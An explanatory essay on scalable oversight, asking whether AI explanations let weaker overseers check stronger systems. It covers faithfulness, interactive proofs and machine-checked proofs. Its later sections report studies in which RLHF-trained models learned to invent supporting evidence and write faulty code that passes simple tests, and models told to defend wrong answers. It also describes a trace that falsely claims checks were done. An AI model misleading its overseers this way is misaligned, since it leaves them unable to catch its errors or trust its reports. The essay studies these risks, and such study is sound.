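# Do AI explanations preserve oversight of judgments humans cannot make themselves?

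## What does it mean to oversee a judgment you could not have made?

Scalable oversight is research on how weaker overseers can supervise AI systems more capable than they are. An overseer is the person or body that must accept, reject or correct a system's judgment. One proposal is to have the system explain its judgment and let the overseer check the explanation. Suppose a medicines panel must approve or refuse a new heart drug. An AI system has processed the records of every trial patient, the animal studies, the genetic data and several thousand papers on related compounds, and has concluded that the drug is safe. The panel's members must vote even though none of them could weigh that much material in a working life.

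The panel does its job if it approves when the AI is right and refuses when the AI is wrong. It could do the first by approving every drug, or the second by refusing every drug, but to do both, its members need to perceive something that tends to be present when the AI's claim is true and absent when it is false. A good track record does not give them this. If the AI has been right about 80 drugs in every 100, the panel has a reason to lean towards approval, but that reason applies equally to the 80 good drugs and the 20 bad ones.

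*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) draws four requirements for an effective overseer from earlier work: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The panel has causal power because it can keep the drug off the market, and we can assume its members are diligent and mean well. But they lack epistemic access, an adequate understanding of the system's output and its risks, which an explanation is meant to provide.

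### Plausible, valid and faithful explanations

An explanation can be good in three ways that are easy to confuse. It is plausible if it convinces the reader, valid if its premises are true and support the answer, and faithful if it reports what produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) separates plausibility from faithfulness and warns that conflating them is dangerous, especially where a faithful account has legal consequences. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), an explanation is plausible if it is convincing, regardless of whether the model was right or the explanation is faithful. Validity needs a separate term because an argument can be good regardless of how the system reached its answer.

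Suppose the heart drug really is safe, but the AI took a shortcut. It judged the drug safe because the file contained the name of a manufacturer whose earlier drugs all proved safe. Engineers could discover this by changing the name and seeing the answer change. The AI might give any of three explanations for its answer.

- "No patient in any trial developed liver damage." This reads like every safety summary the panel has ever seen, and the members believe it. In fact two patients did develop liver damage, for reasons unrelated to the drug, and the trial results played no part in the AI's answer. The explanation is plausible, but neither valid nor faithful.
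- Ninety pages of dosage modelling, with true premises and correct steps, show that the drug cannot reach a harmful concentration in the blood. The members lose the thread by page ten and remain unconvinced. The AI generated the pages after it had settled on the answer. The explanation is valid, but neither plausible nor faithful.
- "The manufacturer's earlier drugs were safe." This is exactly what produced the answer. It persuades nobody on the panel, and rightly, since a company's record is poor evidence about a new compound. The explanation is faithful, but neither plausible nor valid.

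Plausibility is the only one of these properties that the panel can perceive just by reading. Checking validity takes work, and at ninety pages it may take more work than the members can do. They cannot see faithfulness in the text at all. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can directly observe how a model reaches a decision, so researchers assess faithfulness through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions. A panel able to follow the ninety pages could vote correctly on those alone, but it is disputed whether the panel would also need a faithful account.

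People also use "explanation" for different kinds of text, which let readers check different things. If the AI gives reasons (for example, that the drug belongs to a class with a long safe record), the members can weigh them against what they already know. If it cites evidence, they can open the source and see whether the finding is there, though they will not learn what the AI left out. If it gives a derivation, they can test each step, even if they could never have found the whole chain themselves.

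A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. Readers may take it for a record of the model's work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that an account of steps shown to an overseer need not match the model's hidden reasoning or any log of what it did. In one task from their experiment, a user wants a cheap French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service, and the assistant recommends one that is too expensive. The most elaborate trace includes a claim that the assistant re-examined the budget evidence and confirmed that the restaurant met the requirement. The assistant had done neither, and the researchers had generated the claim from a template.

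### Reliance, over-reliance and discrimination

Reliance is how often a person adopts the AI's answer. Over-reliance is adopting it when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish these from trust, which is an attitude and may not match what a person does. They also argue that someone who accepts everything from a highly accurate system is merely complying, not relying on it appropriately, however good the results. Appropriate reliance requires telling right advice from wrong and acting accordingly.

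Discrimination measures that ability. It is the share of right AI answers that a judge accepts minus the share of wrong AI answers that the judge accepts. The judge is the person or model that acts as the overseer in an experiment.

Some researchers define over-reliance more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) adopts a scheme in which people answer before seeing the AI's advice, and they over-rely only if they then switch from a correct answer to a wrong one. This isolates the harm the advice did and suits questions people can answer themselves. But the medicines panel has no first answer worth recording, so the broader definition fits its case better.

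An invented example shows how much accuracy and discrimination can differ. An AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. People accept or reject each answer, and because there are only two options, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Errors caught | Correct final decisions | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
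| Without explanations | 64 (80%) | 10 (50%) | 10 | 74 | 30 points |
| With explanations | 72 (90%) | 15 (75%) | 5 | 77 | 15 points |
| Accepting everything | 80 (100%) | 20 (100%) | 0 | 80 | 0 points |

With explanations, accuracy rises from 74 to 77, but people catch half as many errors and their discrimination also halves. An experimenter who looked only at accuracy would miss this and call the explanations a success. People would get the same totals by judging half of the questions as they did without explanations and accepting the other half unread. Accepting everything with no oversight would be more accurate than either condition.

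Whether the explanations helped overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. They led people to accept eight more right answers and five more wrong ones. If approving a dangerous drug is more than 1.6 times as bad as refusing a safe one (eight divided by five), the explanations did more harm than good. For a medicines panel, the ratio is presumably much higher.

So accuracy alone does not measure oversight. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes an extreme case, OpenTrust, in which the AI chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. On a sample of grade-school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, chose the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would also have been right more than 90% of the time. The paper instead proposes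 measuring how much more strongly the judge believes an AI that argues for the true answer than one that argues for the false answer. If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the AI argues for it, and the false answer 0.6 when the AI argues for that, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29. The score is zero if the AI can persuade the judge equally well of either answer.

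Discrimination has a limitation of its own, since it can fall either because judges see less clearly or because they have become readier to accept. Signal detection theory, which comes from the psychology of perception, keeps the two apart, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) applies it to human oversight, treating the monitoring of an AI system as a search for cues that something is wrong. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart right and wrong answers look to the judge. The criterion, written c, is how much sign of trouble the judge requires before rejecting. If H is the share of wrong answers the judge rejects, F the share of right answers the judge rejects, and z the function that turns a share into a position on the normal curve, then

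d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

In the invented example, explanations lower d′ from 0.84 to 0.61, meaning people see the difference less well, and raise c from 0.42 to 0.98, meaning they are much more inclined to accept. The change in c accounts for much of the drop in discrimination. If d′ had stayed at 0.84 while c rose to 0.98, discrimination would still have dropped from 30 points to about 21.

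The criterion can also move in the opposite direction. Chen and colleagues had five language models act as overseers on 19 tasks like the restaurant one. They varied how detailed the assistant's trace was but kept the recommendation and the evidence the same. The overseers caught almost every planted error throughout (99.3% with no trace, 100% with the most detailed), partly because the evidence against the bad option was always visible. But as the traces grew more detailed, the most susceptible overseer went from rejecting 58% of correct recommendations to rejecting 96%. The two frontier models' rejection rates barely changed. The study doesn't show how people would react, but it does show that experimenters need to measure both how often overseers accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject correct ones, since an overseer that rejects nearly everything will catch nearly every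 error.

### Testing oversight where somebody knows the answer

To calculate any of these figures, a researcher has to know which of the AI's answers are right, and nobody knows that for a judgment nobody can make. Researchers therefore choose questions that somebody can answer but the judges in the study cannot. The AI advises, the judge decides, and researchers use experts or an answer key, hidden from the judge until the end, to score the result. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces studies of reliance on AI to the earlier judge-advisor framework, which psychologists used to study how people take advice from one another.

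Experimenters create the gap between judge and AI in several ways. Some withhold information, for example by showing the passage for a comprehension question to the AI but not to the judge. Others use a weaker model as the judge, or let only the advising model reason at length before it answers. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave a calculator only to the AI. A regulator could run a practice version of the medicines case using old drugs whose safety has been settled by decades of use. It would hide the outcome and have non-specialists vote on an AI's claims with and without its explanations.

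It is uncertain how far such results apply to a system more capable than any human. A judge who lacks a document is in a better position than one who could not understand it, because the right quotation may be all the first judge needs. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues add that the dishonest AI in these experiments is usually following the experimenter's instructions to argue for a false answer, and that methods that do well on questions with known answers may do well only on those. Also, 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, whereas the members of a medicines panel are specialists whom the AI has still surpassed.

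### The dispute

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and obliges providers to help overseers stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that, after this year's amendments, that duty applies from 2 December 2027 to uses such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. A separate provision gives people seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* reproduces this provision with a start date of 2 August 2026. The amendments kept that date but postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, so it is unclear how much force the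 right has before December 2027. The wording also leaves open whether a clear and meaningful explanation must be faithful.

Supporters of explanation as a means of oversight come largely from scalable oversight research. They hold that checking an argument is easier than producing it, so a panel that could never have made the case for the heart drug may still be able to follow it and find the flaw. The critics include researchers who study how language models explain themselves. According to *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, a model that aims at plausibility has different incentives from the person reading its explanation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) holds that the way developers train language models already favours convincing explanations over faithful ones. On this view, a panel that demands explanations from such a system will get more persuasive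 advocacy. The two camps overlap, however. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers before a judge. They expected honest debaters to win because an opponent could expose a lie, which comes close to accepting the critics' point about explanations that nobody challenges.

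## Why might an explanation let a weaker judge check a stronger reasoner?

People often check work they could not have done themselves. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can confirm in a minute that a finished grid breaks no rule. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who has led teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, argues that evaluation is generally easier than generation. He has applied the idea to AI safety research, where an AI system would propose ways to make more capable systems safe and researchers would pick out the good proposals, even if they could not have written them.

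Leike distinguishes a strong version of this claim from a weak one. The strong version is that people can tell every good proposal from every bad one, or at least never accept a bad one. He thinks this is probably false. The weak version is that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them, and he is fairly optimistic about that. He adds that overseers can tolerate rejecting many good proposals, because the AI can easily produce more. A medicines panel can tolerate fewer such rejections, because if it refuses a safe heart drug, patients go without and the AI can't simply supply another.

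A cipher is harder to check than a sudoku. Cryptographers probably spent far more effort learning which attacks a cipher must survive than designing AES, a standard cipher, even though recognising a good cipher or an attack seems easier than devising one. They still cannot prove AES secure. A sudoku is easy to check because everyone knows the rules in advance and can apply them. When people have yet to work out what a good answer looks like, checking may be most of the work.

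Arbital's *Human arguments and AI control*, a post from alignment researcher Paul Christiano's blog, examines whether a layperson could rely on explanations from experts who have no interest in the truth. In one of its examples, physicists help an undergraduate predict the outcome of a new high-energy experiment. The physicists care about neither the student nor the right answer. The student has little time and can influence them only by choosing what they are rewarded for. The arrangement succeeds if the student predicts nearly as well as the physicists would if they cared.

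The post presents this as an open question and reports no results. According to the post, such an experiment also covers only half of the problem. Even if laypeople can evaluate explanations rigorously enough, somebody still has to build AI systems that can explain themselves, and a system that reasons well may lack that ability, as a four-year-old does. Christiano also worries more about how foreign an AI's thinking may be than about how far ahead of its users it is.

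### Interactive proofs

Computer scientists have made one version of the principle exact. In an interactive proof, which Goldwasser and colleagues formalised in the 1980s, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier who has very little. The verifier asks questions, checks the replies, and accepts or rejects the claim. The procedure is sound if it rarely accepts false claims and complete if it rarely rejects true ones:

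- Soundness: if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most δ, whatever the prover does.
- Completeness: if the claim is true and the prover is honest, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − γ.

Together these conditions guarantee a discrimination of at least 1 − γ − δ. The soundness condition also holds for each false claim separately, so a prover gains nothing by arguing eloquently or choosing its lies carefully. An overseer with such a procedure would not need a faithful explanation, and would need the AI to be honest only to be sure of accepting true claims.

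A check that Freivalds published in 1977 shows how this can work. Multiplying two large matrices (grids of numbers) is laborious. Suppose an AI claims that A × B = C, where A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and C has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51). The last entry is wrong, since it should be 50. The verifier can discover this without ever multiplying A by B:

1. Toss a coin for each column to get a random vector t of zeros and ones, say (1, 1).
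2. Multiply B by t, which gives (11, 15).
3. Multiply A by that result, which gives (41, 93).
4. Multiply C by t, which gives (41, 94).
5. Compare the last two results. Since 93 and 94 differ, C is wrong.

The vector (0, 1) would also have exposed the error, but (1, 0) and (0, 0) would not have, so the verifier had exactly a 50% chance of catching it.

The chance of catching a wrong product is at least one half, whatever the size of the matrices. Let D be the difference between the true product and the claimed product C. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, say in row j and column k. Row j of D times t, the vector of coin tosses, is a sum that includes this entry only if t has a 1 in position k. If the other coin tosses stay fixed, changing position k from 0 to 1 changes the sum by the value of that entry, so at most one of the two settings can make the sum zero and hide the error.

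If each round uses fresh coin tosses, a wrong product passes five rounds with probability at most (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, and ten rounds with probability below 1 in 1,000. A correct product always passes. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, five rounds take about 30 million additions and multiplications, while multiplying the matrices the usual way takes about 2 billion.

The AI has to commit to C before the verifier tosses the coins, because an AI that knew t in advance could construct a wrong C that passes. The check also relies on a special property of matrix multiplication, which is that at least half of the possible vectors expose an error, wherever it is and however small.

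### When the person checking makes mistakes

A computer runs Freivalds' check without error, but a person can make mistakes. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out how much of the guarantee remains when a person does the checking. In its protocol, the claim stays the same from round to round. In each round, the person chooses something to check, the language model supplies the relevant details, and the person carries out the check. If a check fails, the person rejects the claim and the review ends. Each passed check adds to a running evidence value, and the person accepts the claim once this value reaches a threshold chosen in advance. If the rounds run out first, the person rejects the claim.

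Each round involves three probabilities:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. For Freivalds' check it is 1/2.
- c is the lowest chance that the person carries out the check correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest model gives an adequate reply when the claim is true.

In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person does incorrectly. It then fails only when the person checks correctly and the check exposes the error, so it passes with probability at most q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q). The evidence value, M, starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1/q̄ after each passed check. The person accepts the claim when M reaches 1/δ, where δ is the chance of accepting a false claim that they will tolerate. If they will tolerate a 5% chance, the threshold is 20.

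The first theorem concerns soundness. If the claim is false, the probability that M ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, however the model adapts its answers, because M is on average no larger after a check than before it. Similarly, a gambler who starts with £1 and plays only games that are fair or worse has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever holding £20.

The second theorem, on completeness, states that if the claim is true and the model is honest, the person accepts with probability at least a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_Kc_K, where K is the number of rounds in which a faultless review reaches the threshold. This bound can shrink quickly. A faultless person using Freivalds' check gets M to 32 after five passes and accepts. A person who does only 90% of checks correctly gets to just under 20 after five passes and needs a sixth. The theorem then guarantees only a 0.9⁶, or 53%, chance that this person accepts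 a correct matrix product, even if every reply from the model is adequate.

Extra checks reduce the risk of accepting a false claim but give a true claim more chances to fail. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a false claim passes each check at most 20% of the time, and the person checking starts at 98.5% reliability and tires slightly with each round. Two checks are enough to keep the chance of accepting a false claim below 10%. With more than eleven checks, the theorem no longer guarantees that the person will accept 80% of true claims.

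In the main example, a language model gives a conference organiser a timetable and claims that it contains no conflicts. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sits on a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, the organiser can refute the claim with one comparison. Accepting the claim takes much more work. For ten sessions, the organiser can write a complete list of 100 requirements. Ten cover the availability of speakers and rooms, and 90 cover whether each of the 45 pairs of sessions clashes over a speaker or a room. If the organiser checks one requirement at random in each round, a timetable with a single conflict has a 1 in 100 chance of failing that round. An organiser who does 90% of checks correctly and tolerates a 5% risk of accepting such a timetable needs 332 passes in a row. The organiser may also follow up anything suspicious, but this doesn't strengthen the guarantee, and if only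 a fifth of the rounds are random, the number needed rises to 1,663.

Checking all 100 requirements once would be far quicker. Random checks are efficient for matrices because half of all possible vectors expose a single wrong entry, whereas a single clash in a timetable violates only one requirement. The explanation of a hard judgment is probably more like the timetable, since page 60 may contain a false premise while every other page is sound.

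Several small checks can catch an error that one large check misses, if the large check is more than a person can do reliably. A person who multiplies two matrices in full will find any error in a claimed product only if they make no mistakes themselves, so the chance of accepting a false product can be as high as their own error rate. With several small checks, a false product is accepted only if it passes every one. Zhang and colleagues compare the two approaches for 20-by-20 matrices, giving the person the same total effort for each. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

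| Way of checking | False products accepted (at most) | True products accepted (at least) | Guaranteed discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | 87.6 points |
| Five rounds of Freivalds' check | 3.3% | 91.1% | 87.9 points |
| One full multiplication, if half as taxing | 3.4% | 96.6% | 93.2 points |

The researchers wanted to accept at most 5% of false products and at least 90% of true ones. Five small rounds meet both targets, while the full multiplication accepts too many false products. Four rounds would be too few and six too many. But the methods in the first two rows guarantee almost the same discrimination and differ mainly in which mistakes they allow. The result also depends on an assumption about how taxing each task is. If the full multiplication were half as taxing as the researchers assumed, it would meet both targets and guarantee more discrimination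 than the small checks.

All of these guarantees depend on numbers that someone has to supply from outside. The most important is q, because passing a check is evidence only if a false claim had a known chance of failing it. Algebra gives that chance for matrices, and a complete list gives it for the timetable. Ordinary prose has no equivalent, so a panel member who questions three steps of a ninety-page argument and gets good answers does not know how likely a false argument was to pass the same questions.

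The person's reliability, c, is also hard to establish. An average success rate from a trial would not be enough, because c has to hold even when a model gives accurate replies arranged so that people misread them.

The simulations that accompany the theory involved only language models. One model defended an answer while another questioned it, with no prescribed checks and no evidence threshold. On 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of the right first answers from Sonnet 4.6, a larger Anthropic model, and 15% of the wrong ones, for a discrimination of 52 points. (These figures count only answers that Sonnet never revised.) On 513 harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of Sonnet's right answers and 32% of its wrong ones, although the difference may be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku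 may have lacked the knowledge to check the difficult claims and challenged only the parts it partly understood. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same harder set, it accepted 73% of right answers and 37% of wrong ones.

They also instructed Sonnet to defend wrong answers on the science questions. Haiku accepted 6% of these answers, or 9% when Sonnet was told that it faced a smaller model and should keep up a convincing defence. These results are encouraging, but they test only two ways of deceiving a verifier, while the soundness theorem covers all of them.

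### Machine-checked mathematics

Mathematics comes closest to meeting the theorems' requirements. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI can write a statement and its proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step. The proof counts if the program compiles with no added axioms and no use of "sorry", the keyword that stands in for a missing piece. Unless Lean itself has a bug, a false statement cannot pass, however long the proof is. The human overseer can therefore concentrate on reading the statement without having to follow the proof.

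On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said it was releasing many Lean versions and promised more. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

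A month earlier, OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. According to OpenAI, as reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. That fits the claim that checking is easier than producing, though an AI also translated the solution into Lean.

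Lean does not test whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. Suppose a mathematician wants a proof that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime, a famous open problem. An AI writes the statement in Lean as "there are infinitely many numbers p for which p or p + 2 is prime". Lean will accept a proof of this, because it follows from there being infinitely many primes. A careful reader can spot the "or" in a one-line statement, but such errors are harder to spot when the statement rests on hundreds of definitions.

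The written proof may also differ from the one in Lean. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², an error that substituting x = 0 reveals. Asked to write this argument in Lean, the model instead returned a correct proof based on the right factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean program compiled, which confirmed the theorem, but the original argument was still wrong.

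Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in the Navier–Stokes work. The paper bounds the derivatives of one function using four additional derivatives of another, but the closest result in the Lean code uses five, which makes it weaker. The researchers do not claim that the paper's proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two different proofs.

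If Hansen is right, someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can accept it. But their justification is the Lean proof, and a mathematician who borrows an intermediate result from the paper may be using something Lean has never checked. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem an algorithm can solve. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often translations go wrong in practice.

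Outside mathematicians have been slower to confirm the 722 manuscripts than OpenAI was to release them. The manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science. At publication, mathematicians had not confirmed the best-known claims, and the independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted had not endorsed them, according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others. OpenAI said an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers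 on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Lean would have caught that error if someone had formalised the faulty step as written.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the majority that lack a Lean proof. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. He warned that acceptance would take time. To check the manuscripts without Lean proofs, mathematicians still have to read long arguments from a system that may know more than they do.

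### Judgments without such checks

Zhang and colleagues restrict their framework to claims that are definitely true or false and that a person with limited resources can check. This excludes preferences, creative work and contested judgments. It also excludes claims whose evidence is unavailable and many questions about how a program will behave on every possible input.

The panel can check only part of the evidence on the heart drug's safety. It can recompute a dosage table or compare a quotation with the trial records. But suppose two of 6,000 patients developed liver damage and the AI's summary left this out. Panel members who drew patient records at random would have to read about 4,700 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one case. If the trial doctors never recorded the damage, even reading every record would not reveal it, because comparing a claim with its source does not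 show that the source is right.

Other parts of the decision have no comparable check. The panel may need to judge whether the results will hold for patients older than any in the trials, or whether the drug's benefits justify a small risk of stroke. Members can question the AI's reasoning at length, but they cannot know how often their questions would fail to expose a bad argument. The AI's training may also have favoured arguments that hold up under such questioning.

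## Why might demanding explanations select for persuasion instead?

An overseer who cannot fully check an argument has to judge it partly by how good it looks. Critics of using explanations for oversight argue that this changes what the AI produces. Training a system on reviewers' approval reinforces whatever wins approval, even if it has nothing to do with being right. The critics often appeal to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people optimise for it. For example, the number of patients a clinic sees may be a fair sign of how hard its staff work, but once funding depends on that number, the clinic can raise it by cutting appointments to four minutes.

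### The counting argument

In 2022, readers debated this problem in the comments on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Leike's plan to have AI help with safety research. One critic asked readers to imagine every possible ten-page document. Some would look like good safety proposals to a reviewer, and some of those would also be good. But the critic argued that being good is a complicated extra condition, and that in such a large space each such condition shrinks the number of candidates exponentially, so nearly all the proposals that look good would be bad.

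Another comment illustrated the argument with invented numbers. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of 10,000 bits. Perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them are coherent English, 2²⁰⁰ are proposals that look promising to a reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ are proposals that would work. A promising proposal picked at random would then have a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of working, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Each bit of selection halves the field, so the AI needs 100 bits of selection towards truth on top of whatever makes its proposals look promising. Selecting harder for appearance can't supply those 100 bits, though something else might.

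Longer reviews would leave fewer promising proposals. The guess in the same discussion is 2³⁰⁰ promising proposals for the quick ratings used in training, and 2¹⁵⁰ for an expert who thinks for five years. Even the five-year review would leave about 10¹⁵ promising proposals for every one that works.

A defender of Leike's approach replied that the argument applies equally to people. Most documents a human could write that look like good research would also be bad, yet human research makes progress. The defender suggested asking instead what would happen if you delegated the work to a sociopathic human. The critic answered that people who write their own proposals can observe their own reasoning, so they can trust the process as well as the result. Readers get some of this benefit when a writer explains how they reached a conclusion, because people find it harder to fake a whole train of thought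 than a conclusion. But an AI may think so differently from us that it would find it easier to fake a human-looking train of thought than to produce a real one.

The reply does defeat the counting argument. The proportion of bad documents among all convincing ones would matter only if writers chose among them at random, and they don't. If 30% of a research group's promising proposals turn out to work, the convincing but bad proposals that nobody wrote don't change that figure. Whether a convincing document is good depends on how its writer searched for it. Researchers mostly try to solve the problem and then write up what they found, whereas a system trained on approval searches for approval. This is a good reason to worry about such a system, regardless of any count. It would apply equally to a person who cared only about approval, which is why the sociopath is a useful comparison.

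The disagreement is then about whether it is easier for a system to fool its reviewers or to do good work. The defender conceded that fooling them is easier when the review is short, but thought that good work soon becomes easier when the review is long and includes well-informed critics. The subject matters too. The critic held that people can evaluate work reliably only where they have precise formal concepts, as in mathematics and much of physics, and that AI safety has few of these. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests starting with safety research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and using the results to help with the more conceptual kind.

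### Choosing the best of twenty explanations

A small calculation shows how much damage searching for approval can do. Suppose an explanation of a wrong answer convinces the medicines panel 10% of the time, and an explanation of a right answer does so 90% of the time. If the AI writes one explanation for each answer, the panel's discrimination, the gap between these two rates, is 80 percentage points.

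Now suppose the AI privately drafts 20 explanations and submits the one most likely to convince. If the answer is wrong, the chance that all 20 drafts fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the AI has a convincing draft about 88% of the time. If the answer is right, it almost always has one. Discrimination falls to 12 points, even though the panel judges each explanation as well as before.

| Explanations drafted | Wrong answers that convince | Right answers that convince | Discrimination | Chance that a convincing answer is right, if half of all answers are |
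|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | 80 points | 90% |
| 5 | 41% | almost 100% | 59 points | 71% |
| 20 | 88% | almost 100% | 12 points | 53% |
| 50 | 99.5% | almost 100% | 0.5 points | 50% |

If the AI is right about 80% of drugs, a convincing explanation should raise the panel's confidence from 80% to 97% when the AI drafts only one explanation, but only to 82% when it drafts 20.

The example assumes that the AI can predict which draft will convince reviewers. A system trained on thousands of reviewers' ratings might come close. Drafting 20 wrong products wouldn't help the AI pass Freivalds' check, because it can't predict the coin tosses, but a panel's reactions to a familiar style of argument are easier to predict.

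The example also assumes that the drafts succeed or fail independently, which is unlikely if they all defend the same wrong answer. Suppose the panel always spots the error in half of the wrong answers, however the AI explains them, and each draft defending one of the others has a 20% chance of convincing the panel. A single draft still succeeds 10% of the time, but 20 drafts produce a convincing one for only 49% of wrong answers. In the extreme case, where the panel either always or never spots a given error, extra drafts don't help the AI. But training involves far more than 20 attempts, and later attempts build on the ones that worked.

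When judgments are a matter of degree, picking the option that looks best may still help. Suppose a proposal's apparent quality is its true quality plus the reviewer's error, and that the two are independent and normally distributed. If the errors have four times the variance of true quality, a proposal that looks five units better than average is, on average, one unit better. A reviewer who picks it gains something, though much less than they think. This calculation assumes that errors are equally likely for every proposal. The critics expect worse from a powerful system because it may seek out the unusual proposals that reviewers misjudge most.

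### What training on approval does

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare the model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the first model to produce outputs that the second predicts people will prefer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues tested whether this training makes a model's errors harder to catch. They trained models on questions about long passages and on programming tasks, then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether each output was correct.

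After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks, though nobody had asked them to mislead anyone. People accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming tasks. In the reading task, the models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. In the programming task, they wrote faulty programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests people tried.

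These increases alone don't show whether people became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or just more willing to accept any answer. The models were also much weaker than today's, and a reviewer with a whole day might have caught more errors. But the study shows that an ordinary training method can produce the effect without any intention to deceive.

Models can also do this on request. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, told three models to argue that the second-best answer to a common-sense question was definitely correct. They asked people to rate how convincing these answers were for 500 questions, from 1 to 5, before and after reading the explanations. GPT-4's explanations raised the average from 2.96 to 3.53. The other two models' explanations raised it by only 0.06 and 0.10. The researchers deliberately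 picked wrong answers that were nearly as good as the right ones. They also didn't measure how much an explanation would have raised the rating of the right answer, so the results don't show whether explanations affect people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Does AI persuasion favour the truth?

The panel could learn something from being persuaded if AI systems were much more persuasive when right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they are by telling a language model which answer to argue for. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with the model, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. The questions were hard enough that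 people in a preliminary study got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

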